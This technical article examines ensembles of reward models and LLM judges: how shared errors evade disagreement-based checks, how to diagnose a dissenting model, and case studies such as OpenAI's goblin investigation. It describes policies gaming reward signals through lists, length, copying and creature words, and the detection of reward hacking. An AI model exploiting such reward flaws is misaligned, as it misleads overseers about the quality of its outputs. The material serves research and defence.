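The models on the similar and diverse panels are equally accurate, each with a total error variance of 1. The diverse panel disagrees twice as much, but its mean has a third of the error variance, so a developer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would pick the worse panel. When models are equally accurate, the panel that disagrees more always has the more accurate mean, because disagreement and the error variance of the mean add up to the error variance of a single model.

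High disagreement isn't a sign of safety either. The models in the noisy panel disagree most, and their mean score is the least accurate because the individual models are worse. A developer can use disagreement to rank panels only if they already know how accurate each panel's models are.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), which covers training policies on the scores of several LLM judges, acknowledges that its method leaves the judges' shared biases in place. Its filter drops the responses on which the judges disagree most, so mistakes that all the judges make stay in the training data. The filter could also discard a case where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the others miss.

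### What search does with the shared part

The bound on overstatement from best-of-n sampling depends on v, the error variance of the combined score, so it includes the shared error in full. The proof is short. Let z₁ to z_K be the errors in the combined scores of K responses. For any t above zero, e raised to t times the largest error is at most the sum of all K terms e^(t × z). If the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, each term averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

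expected largest error ≤ (ln K) / t + t × v / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2 × v × ln K). The overstatement of the chosen response can't exceed the largest error, so it has the same bound.

With 16 responses, the bound is about 1.82 for the similar panel (v = 0.6) and 1.05 for the diverse one (v = 0.2). The diverse panel's bound would not reach 1.82 until there were 4,096 responses. Adding more models of the same kind to the similar panel would lower its bound only slightly. It would stay above 1.66 because v can't fall below the shared variance of 0.5.

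These figures are upper limits, and typical results are milder. If true quality and the errors are both normally distributed and true quality has a variance of 1, the similar panel overstates the quality of the response it chooses from 16 by 0.84 on average, and the diverse panel by 0.32. The chosen response is worse than the best one available by 0.37 for the similar panel and 0.15 for the diverse panel. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, error correlation and number of responses under similar assumptions, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the upper limit.

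The bound also holds when a search uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, provided that the errors remain centred on zero with equally light tails whatever those earlier scores were. Policy training can break this condition because it moves the policy toward text on which the models' calibration fails.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

It might seem that a clever enough statistic could separate quality from shared error, given enough scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero for the prompt. Add h to the true quality of each response and subtract it from the shared error:

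(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

The scores are the same as before, and so is anything calculated from them, including their variance and correlations. But the true qualities are different, so the panel's mean has a different error.

Suppose all five models score a long response 2 and a short one 0. Two quite different situations fit those scores:

| | Long response | Short response |
|---|---|---|
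| Score from every model | 2 | 0 |
| Situation 1: true quality | 2 | 0 |
| Situation 1: shared error | 0 | 0 |
| Situation 2: true quality | 0 | 2 |
| Situation 2: shared error | 2 | −2 |

The panel picks the better response in the first situation and the worse one in the second. Collecting more scores from the same models wouldn't help, because h can be chosen for any number of responses and cancels for any number of models.

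There are two ways to separate quality from the errors that all the models share. One is to assume something about how quality and shared errors behave, as CARE does when it looks for hidden factors behind the scores, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption. The other is to compare the scores with a reference from outside the panel.

### What one anchor can get wrong

If an anchor measured quality perfectly, subtracting it from the scores would leave only the models' errors. Most anchors have errors of their own, which look like errors that the whole panel shares. If the anchor's errors are unrelated to the panel's and have variance τ², the error variance of the mean appears to be v + τ². The disagreement doesn't change, because the anchor's error cancels just as c did.

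If the anchor had an error variance of 0.5, the diverse panel would appear to have an error variance of 0.7, which is more than the similar panel's true 0.6. The developer would wrongly conclude that the diverse panel's models share an error.

An anchor that shares the panel's errors is more dangerous because it hides them. Suppose the anchor for the similar panel is another reward model with exactly the same shared error, so that it measures q + c. Subtracting its score removes c, so the panel's error variance appears in the audit to be 0.1 instead of 0.6.

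*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that existing methods assume there is no shared error and do not check for it. The paper derives an estimator of shared error that assumes a single common factor accounts for all of it. Every real panel tested failed the preliminary check of that assumption, so the estimator remains unvalidated.

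### Two independent anchors

Two anchors with unrelated errors can remove the noise that one anchor adds. The developer measures the panel's error against each anchor separately, multiplies the two measurements for each response, and averages the products. If z is the true error of the panel's mean and η₁ and η₂ are the anchors' errors (all averaging zero), this estimates

average of (z − η₁)(z − η₂) = v − cov(z, η₁) − cov(z, η₂) + cov(η₁, η₂)

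Each covariance is zero if the two errors in it are unrelated. When all three are zero, only v remains. Afrin and Shihab checked this with 200,000 simulated errors whose true variance was 0.625:

| Error variance of each anchor | Estimate with one anchor | Estimate with two anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.871 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 1.626 | 0.623 |

The formula also shows that when the anchors aren't independent, errors they share make the panel look worse than it is, while errors an anchor shares with the panel make the panel look better. Using two reward models trained on similar data as anchors would probably cause both problems. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a reward model from outside the panel.

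One test used two real anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral, to rank eight responses per prompt from a small Qwen model. On school mathematics problems, the anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to favour opposite responses. The anchors also gave different estimates of the quality lost by following the panel on those prompts, 4.0 and 7.3. Anchors therefore seem least reliable on open-ended questions, where developers most need reward models because they cannot check the answers automatically.

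### A valid but uninformative guarantee

Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-anchor method into a certificate, a guarantee calculated from data. The developer takes two responses to each of m prompts and measures the difference in the panel's error between them, once with each anchor. Half the average product of the two differences estimates v. Using differences removes any constant offset that both responses to a prompt share. Because m prompts give only an estimate, the developer adds a safety margin and uses the total to calculate a limit on the overstatement.

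They tried this on mathematics problems, with the exact answer check as one anchor and the Llama-based reward model as the other. The estimate of v was tiny, with a median of 0.017. But they had only 80 pairs of responses, and for scores between 0 and 1 the safety margin was

4 × √(ln 40 / (2 × 80)) ≈ 0.61

The margin was about 36 times the estimate. In all 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of responses, the resulting limit was no tighter than the one already set by the range of the scores. For lost quality, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the limit was 1, which is the largest loss possible.

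The certificate was valid, but its statements would have been true of any panel. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. A developer could check that many automatically, but would struggle to do so with human judgements.

### Five habits that whole panels rewarded

The undesirable patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their policies' responses show that shared errors occur in practice. They measured how common five such patterns became during training with 770-million-parameter reward models. One policy trained on the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining, and others trained on the individual models.

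| Task | Responses after training on the panel's mean | Training data of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | About 50% contain a list | About 8% contain a list, among preferred and rejected replies alike |
| TL;DR | Summaries are twice as long | Preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones |
| TL;DR | Overlap with the original post has doubled | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
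| XSum/NLI | Summaries are shorter | Labels for factual consistency, with no preference pairs |
| XSum/NLI | A smaller share of the text is numerals | Labels for factual consistency, with no preference pairs |

The policy trained on the panel behaved much like those trained on single models. Three of the five individual reward models also drove the share of lists to about 50%, and all five led to shorter news summaries with fewer numerals.

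The two habits on XSum/NLI make sense because the reward models there check whether the source article supports the summary, and a short summary without numbers contains little that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model rewards such summaries, which would explain why panels brought only small gains on that task.

In one example of real output from the Helpfulness task, every reward model on the panel gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that failed to answer the question. In another example, only one model gave an off-topic reply a positive score, so the panel could correct the mistake.

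Some of these habits may be less harmful than others. Many people like lists, and no human judges rated the lists in this experiment. But the policies moved far beyond anything in the annotators' data, and whole panels of reward models gave their outputs high scores.

### Why the models extrapolate alike

A small bias in the shared training data can grow into a large shared error. Suppose annotators slightly prefer longer summaries, and most summaries in the data have 20 to 40 words. Five reward models trained on this data learn to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per extra word. A 35-word summary then gets about 0.2 points more for its length than a 25-word one, which may well be correct.

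Now the policy writes a summary that is 100 words longer than usual, and the extra words don't help readers. The models overrate it by 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points. The mean score is 2 points too high, while the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.14. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean still leaves the score 1.86 points too high, and taking the minimum leaves it 1.8 points too high. The models disagree more about this summary than about an ordinary one, but far too little to reveal an error of that size.

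Eisenstein and colleagues use earlier work on classifiers to explain the same failure. A panel estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, where small differences between the models change how they classify an example. It underestimates uncertainty far from the training data, where the same error can lead all the models to place an example on the same side of the boundary. Eisenstein and colleagues add that other methods that ignore distance from the training data, such as dropout, may fail in the same way.

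Reward models can diverge on unfamiliar text and still share errors. They diverge on features about which the training data provide no evidence, and agree on features that the data weakly favour. Averaging the scores reduces the errors that differ between models, so a policy trained on the mean gains most from the errors they share. A variance penalty adds to this effect because it favours responses on which the models agree, whether their scores are right or wrong.

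Lists fit this account less well, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The models' shared tendency may have come from pretraining on the same collection of web pages.

### Shared errors across model families

Using reward models from different families should reduce the errors that come from shared data. Two large studies from 2025 measured how much this can help with ordinary language models, using questions with known answers.

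Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

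Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was 2.2 percentage points higher when models shared a developer and 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by 5.0 points, less than a shared developer (6.6) or a shared base architecture (7.6).

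Some pairs of models that made similar errors had no visible connection. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. A developer who put both on a panel for variety would in effect count one model twice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

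similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each 90% accurate on questions with four options would agree 81% of the time by chance. If they agreed 90% of the time, their similarity would be about 0.46. The measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so it also captures cases where two models almost chose the same answer.

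The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions made the models only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that LLM judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. A strong model from another company may therefore be a poor anchor, because it could share enough of a panel's errors to hide them.

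Neither study tested reward models, and both relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models can pick the same one without having learned it from a common source. Even so, averaging a panel's scores does not remove a mistake that every model makes, whatever its origin.

More accurate models can be the better choice even when their errors are more alike. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers ranked applicants with different language models. Employers hired the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

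The same pattern appears in other settings. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and the majority vote on only 84.3%.

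In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges re-examined 92 medical verdicts that a decision model had got wrong. They gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from their general tendencies.

The average correlation between errors doesn't show how often a whole panel fails at once. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors shared by most judges and errors concentrated in a smaller group call for different voting methods, even when the overall correlation is the same. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find shared mistakes.

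Those examples shouldn't come only from the queue of disputed cases. If a whole panel is wrong about 5% of responses, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, while a sample of the 200 most disputed responses may contain none.

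## Testing whether the odd model is broken

Detecting an error that the whole panel shares requires evidence from outside the panel. A single dissenting model is easier to investigate, because many of the likely causes are ordinary faults in software or training data, and the quickest tests for them take minutes. It makes sense to run those tests first and slower ones only if the model passes.

### Reproducing the score

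The developer should first rescore the disputed response outside the training pipeline, ideally by itself, at full numerical precision, and with the example code that came with the reward model. If the new score agrees with the other models' scores, the fault is in the pipeline, and the developer should be able to find it by changing one setting at a time.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how many settings can affect a reward model's test results. RewardBench includes a tool that measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. A user ran it three times on the same model and data, changing only the batch size (the number of texts the model processes at once). Accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%, although batch size should make no difference.

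The maintainers found several causes, one of which affected reward models built on DeBERTa. When they put five copies of the same text in one batch, the model scored them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, without any warning or error. A model with a different architecture scored all five copies −1.11. On a panel, a difference of 0.7 between identical texts could easily look like real disagreement.

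Another cause was truncation. A reward model reads the whole response but gives its score at one position, normally the marker that ends the text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that the values at all other positions are meaningless and almost always negative. In one of the cases that Interconnects describes, the software cut off the end of some texts and failed to add the marker, even though the maintainers had switched that option on. This left the pipeline with no valid place to read the score. The typical sign is low scores on long responses, whatever their quality. Short responses can also get low scores if there is a fault in the padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long.

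Some extreme scores on unfinished responses are deliberate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that reward models score these responses unpredictably and recommends giving them a fixed penalty instead. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, uses a penalty of −10. If the code records that penalty as one model's score, the model will look like an outlier even though it never scored the response. You can recognize this error because every unfinished response will have exactly the same score.

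A wrong prompt template is harder to spot. The template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins, and each reward model should be run with the template used in its training. The table shows results on 985 pairs of responses for the model in the user's complaint. The "fixes" are the maintainers' two changes to truncation and padding.

| Settings | Accuracy, batches of 1 | Accuracy, batches of 5 | Average score of preferred responses |
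|---|---|---|---|
| Correct template, with fixes | 45.2% | 45.6% | 3.61 |
| Wrong template, with fixes | 46.6% | 46.7% | 2.68 |
| Wrong template, without fixes | 43.1% | 47.7% | 2.64 |

The wrong template lowered the average score by almost a full point but changed accuracy by little more than one percentage point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the error. If the developer had calibrated the model with the correct template, the error would show up on a panel because all the model's scores would be too low.

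The model may also have the wrong output layer. An ordinary reward model should have exactly one output, but the standard Hugging Face code for reward models can produce several, and many published models have more than one. Some need them because they rate several qualities separately, but a pipeline that reads the wrong output will get a score for something else. A simple checksum comparison with the intended version can rule out a stale checkpoint (an old copy of the weights).

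Even a correctly built model will show small differences in accuracy between batch sizes. A strong one in the same account was right on 76.4% of pairs in batches of 1 and 77.6% in batches of 20. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic reduced these differences but did not remove them, and Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3% as unavoidable. This error matters most for models that score good and bad responses almost equally.

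If both runs give the same score, the model may still be broken. Matching scores rule out a fault in the pipeline, unless both runs used the same faulty configuration file.

### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known software fault in this field. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. While reorganizing the code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest.

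Such a mistake would usually produce gibberish, which someone would notice quickly. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the policy close to natural language. The team had told its human labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can by pulling a cord.

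A panel makes this fault easier to detect, because a reversed model ranks responses in the opposite order from the others. The rank correlation between two models' scores runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. If sound models on the panel typically correlate at 0.5 with one another, a reversed one should correlate at about −0.5 with each of them.

The test needs many responses. Model E from the earlier example ranked y1, y2 and y3 in the opposite order from A, B, C and D, but a model that ranked three responses at random would do so one time in six. Negating E's scores also doesn't make them match the others, because they become −0.8, −4.0 and 1.5, while the other models give about 0.8, 0.3 and 0.95. With four responses to each of 100 prompts, random rankings would give an average correlation within about 0.06 of zero two times out of three, so an average of −0.5 would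 clearly not be due to chance.

The damage from a reversed model depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose four models give a response the score r and a fifth, with its sign reversed, gives −r. The mean is 0.6r, so training still moves in the right direction, but more weakly. The minimum is −|r|, because the reversed model gives the lowest score to good responses and the other four give the lowest score to bad ones. The minimum is highest when r is zero, so training would steer the policy toward mediocre responses.

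A mildly negative relationship probably has a cause other than a reversed sign. The model in the RewardBench complaint has "cost" in its name, which suggests that its developers meant a high score to count against a response. But with the correct template, it scored the better response higher 45.2% of the time. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise that only to 54.8%, so it probably measures something other than the overall quality that the labels record.

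Bad training data can also reverse a ranking. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. Comparing the odd model's current scores with those saved before the fault can distinguish bad fine-tuning from a sign error. A sign error reverses the sign of every score but leaves its size unchanged, apart from numerical noise, whereas bad fine-tuning also changes the sizes.

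### Known pairs and past results

The next step is to run the model on a fixed set of response pairs in which one response is indisputably better. Some pairs should be very easy, such as a correct sum against a wrong one, or a clear reply against random words. Any working reward model should get nearly all of these easy pairs right, so failures point to a serious fault.

The developer should save every score from the first run and repeat the run after each change to the model or the software. The saved scores are more useful than the accuracy because they show which choices changed. Suppose a model chose correctly on 770 of 1,000 pairs last month and on 760 today. If only ten choices changed, all between responses with nearly equal scores, numerical noise could explain the drop. If 110 choices changed, 60 for the worse and 50 for the better, the accuracy would drop by the same amount, but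 something would clearly have altered the model.

A model can also do well on a fixed test set for the wrong reasons. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that the correct solution in every RewardBench mathematics pair had its final answer in a box, while the wrong one had it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, evidently because it had learned to favor boxed answers.

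The successor test, RewardBench 2, has similar shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding such shortcuts automatically, found them in several of the test's subsets. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the correct label almost perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. Headings predicted the label in the factuality subset, and teacher-like openings predicted it in the mathematics subset. Even the ties subset, which was designed to make the labels neutral, remained sensitive to length.

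A fixed test set can show that a model has changed, but a model can be faulty even if its results stay the same. The set also covers only the kinds of text its designers thought of.

### Finding where the model dissents

If the model passes these checks, the developer should find out which kinds of responses it scores differently from the panel. To do this, the developer can subtract the panel's median from the model's calibrated score for each response, then average the differences within groups of responses. Useful groupings are topic, language, length, format and source (the policy or dataset the response came from).

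Suppose a model scores 2,000 responses, 200 of them in German, an average of 0.2 points below the panel median. It might be slightly strict on all of them, or it might score the German responses 2 points too low and match the median on the rest. The second pattern would more likely come from a problem with German text than from strict standards.

Simple counts can measure many features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five biases involving such features. It measures length by the number of characters and paragraphing by the number of line breaks.

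Searching through many groups will turn up false positives. Among 40 groups with no real difference, about two will look significant at the usual 5% level. Looking for patterns in one half of the responses and confirming them in the other helps guard against this. Groups also overlap, so if the German responses are the longest, length could be the real cause of the disagreement. Disagreement concentrated in one group also doesn't prove that the model is faulty, because it might be the only one on the panel that learned from good German data.

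### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company traced a strange habit to a single reward signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

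With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation". OpenAI then checked where the mentions came from. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, called Nerdy, told the model to be playful with language. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

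A playful personality might mention goblins more often anyway, so this didn't show that training was at fault. The team next used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

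The signal showed no such preference in almost a quarter of the datasets, so checking only one could have missed it. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the scores differed. Outputs with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, which the signal was supposed to reward. A stricter test would change only "a little goblin" to "a little problem" and score the answer again.

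The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. It believes the mentions spread partly because some rewarded outputs containing them became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the next model more likely to produce them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

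OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to talk about animals or creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

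People noticed the problem through the repetition, since a single goblin is harmless. No failing test or jump in a training metric revealed it. Removing the faulty signal didn't undo what the models had already learned from it, so a developer who finds such a fault should also search the stored training data.

### Testing one feature at a time

OpenAI already had a suspect word, but *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find suspect features automatically. The method generates possible explanations for a reward model's preferences, tests them by changing the relevant feature of a response, and keeps those that pass. From just 50 pairs of responses, it found six features that a policy might exploit in one Mistral-based reward model. Fine-tuning three reward models on examples built from such features improved their results on tests of resistance to reward hacking and largely preserved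 their general accuracy.

A reward model may be right to favor a feature, so the test should compare its choices with people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses that differed in one suspected feature and measured how often reward models and people chose differently. Across a set of these features, the correlation with the trained models' preferences averaged +0.36, while the correlation with human preferences was −0.12, so people slightly disliked what the models rewarded. Retraining on the altered pairs reduced the disagreement with people by only 6.9%.

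### Changing the style and changing the content

The same idea works as a general test, even when no particular model is suspected of being faulty. A sound reward model should give nearly the same score when someone changes an irrelevant detail and a clearly different score when they change the substance. The test needs both parts because a broken model that gives every response a score of 1 would pass the first, and one that returns random numbers might seem to pass the second.

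Suppose the developer tests model E's score of 4.0 for y2 in this way and gets the following results:

| Version of y2 | E's score | Average of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Same text without its headings | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Same headings, with the main fact wrong | 3.9 | −0.9 |

These results would show that E rewards the headings regardless of the facts, so its disagreement on y2 would deserve no weight.

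Real results are rarely so clear, because sound models fail such tests too. Wu's team altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated typing errors or reworded the text. A few applied to only one subject, such as a change that added the comment "bad" to every line of both programs in a pair. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Among the seven conventional models, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

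The team also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives their accuracy before and after the changes.

| Type of pair | Standard training | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
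| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The second model was less accurate on the original pairs but more accurate on the altered ones in every category except safety. An ordinary model may thus lose 10 to 20 points, so it is useful to check whether a dissenting model loses much more than the others on the same changes. Wu and colleagues also found that some changes moved a model's scores drastically without changing its ranking, so a developer should check both.

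The developer also has to check that the edits have the intended effect. A language model that paraphrases a response may change its meaning, and even adding quotation marks can make an answer slightly worse. Wu's team dealt with this mostly by making the same change to both responses in a pair and comparing the rankings before and after. People should still read a sample of the edits.

Researchers have proposed using such tests to detect reward hacking automatically, but the evidence that this works is weaker than it looks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 episodes of training in video games, simulated robots and similar environments. On the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled, the automatic detectors found 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of the cases they flagged were reward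 hacking.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, a later version of the paper, gives the same two figures for stress tests. But in the 2025 version, those figures came from six detectors that did not alter any inputs. The detectors looked for unusual statistics, such as sudden jumps in reward, and some compared the reward directly with the true objective. A developer who could measure a chat assistant's true objective would have little need for a reward model. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how well stress tests would work on a reward model.

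Stress tests also reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. A reward model could pass tests with all 28 of Wu's changes and still give responses higher scores for mentioning goblins.

### Reading the responses it scores highest

The most resource-intensive check looks for faults in the responses the dissenting model scores highest. The developer runs a large best-of-n search with that model as the only scorer and has people read the winners. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 16 responses will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so a larger search finds responses with more extreme scores. It helps to run the same search with a trusted model from the panel for comparison, because every reward model gives high scores to some odd responses.

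By examining optimized outputs, Ziegler's team found that their policies for summarizing text had mostly learned to copy. The policies took 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries whole from the source. Labelers still preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Copying did make the summaries accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were free of unsupported claims.

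The reward model had correctly learned what the labelers chose. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labelers who wanted to work fast could pick the summary that copied text. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better. A test on held-out pairs from the same labelers would have missed the problem, because those labels favored copying too.

The responses that the odd model scores highest are most informative when they have a feature in common. Scale Labs trained policies with verifiers, models that check a response against a list of written criteria. Weak verifiers produced large gains in medicine and science that disappeared when stronger verifiers scored the same responses. The verifiers' mistakes fell into a few recurring types, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or counting something the response only implied.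 Stronger verifiers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Reading the responses can miss faults too. People can quickly recognize repetition or flattery, but they may not notice a false claim about a drug. The search also covers only what the current policy is likely to write, and further training could lead the policy to write responses that nobody has seen yet.

### Matching faults to their signs

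Several faults can produce the same outlier score, so the pattern of scores across many responses is a better guide to the fault than any single score. The table lists the main faults and the test that would confirm each.

| Fault | Usual sign | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompt template | Scores shift together, while accuracy may hardly change | Score the same responses with the template from the model's training |
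| Truncation or padding error | Low scores that depend on length, whatever the quality | Score the full response alone and check that its end marker is present |
| Length penalty recorded as a score | The same extreme number on every unfinished response | Look for that number in the training code |
| Batching or precision error | Identical texts get different scores | Score several copies together, then one alone in 32-bit arithmetic |
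| Wrong output layer | Scores only weakly related to quality | Check the number of outputs and which one the pipeline reads |
| Stale checkpoint | Scores match those saved from an older version | Compare the checksums of the weight files |
| Reversed sign | Strongly negative rank correlation with the panel | Negate the scores and compare them with saved ones |
| Harmful or reversed training labels | Reversed preferences, with scores of new sizes | Inspect the labels and retrain without the suspect data |
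| Reward for an irrelevant feature | Dissent concentrated on one format, length or word | Remove the feature and leave the rest of the response alone |
| Insensitivity to content | Scores barely move when an answer becomes wrong | Change one important fact |
| Weakness that nobody suspected | The highest-scoring responses share a strange habit | Repeat the search on new prompts, then test the habit as a single feature |

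## Testing whether the odd model is right

A reward model that disagrees with the others can pass every fault test and still be wrong. The tests rule out only obvious faults, and the other models may have passed them too. The usual reason to trust the others is that they outnumber it, but their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they make the same mistakes.

### What four votes are worth

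Suppose five reward models each choose the better of two responses 70% of the time, and the developer starts with no idea which response is better. Four models choose response A and one chooses B. If their errors are independent, this split has a probability of 0.7⁴ × 0.3 when A is better and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 when B is better. The ratio of these probabilities is

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

The odds are therefore 12.7 to 1 against the dissenter, so it has a 7% chance of being right. But if the four always err together, they count as a single model that is right 70% of the time. The dissenter is just as accurate, so the odds are even.

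For the situations in between, suppose the four models give one shared answer in a fraction c of cases and answer independently in the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then c.

| Correlation between the four models' errors | Odds for the majority | Chance that the dissenter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 to 1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 to 1 | 32% |
| 0.39 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
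| 1 | Even | 50% |

Four independent models with this accuracy would all be wrong less than 1% of the time, so even a rare shared failure accounts for most of the cases in which all four are wrong. This is why a correlation of only 0.1 cuts the odds so much. The 0.39 is the average Kohli measured for nine LLM judges. Other patterns of shared error would give different odds, and the calculation assumes that the dissenter's errors are unrelated to the others'.

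A model can dissent alone without being faulty. Five independent models that are each 70% accurate would split four to one on 39% of comparisons. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) show in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that disagreement becomes almost certain as a panel of independent advisers grows, even as its majority becomes more reliable. They also show how much a narrow vote should lower confidence. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. For independent advisers like these, only the margin matters, so an 8–6 majority is no more likely to be right than a 2–0 majority.

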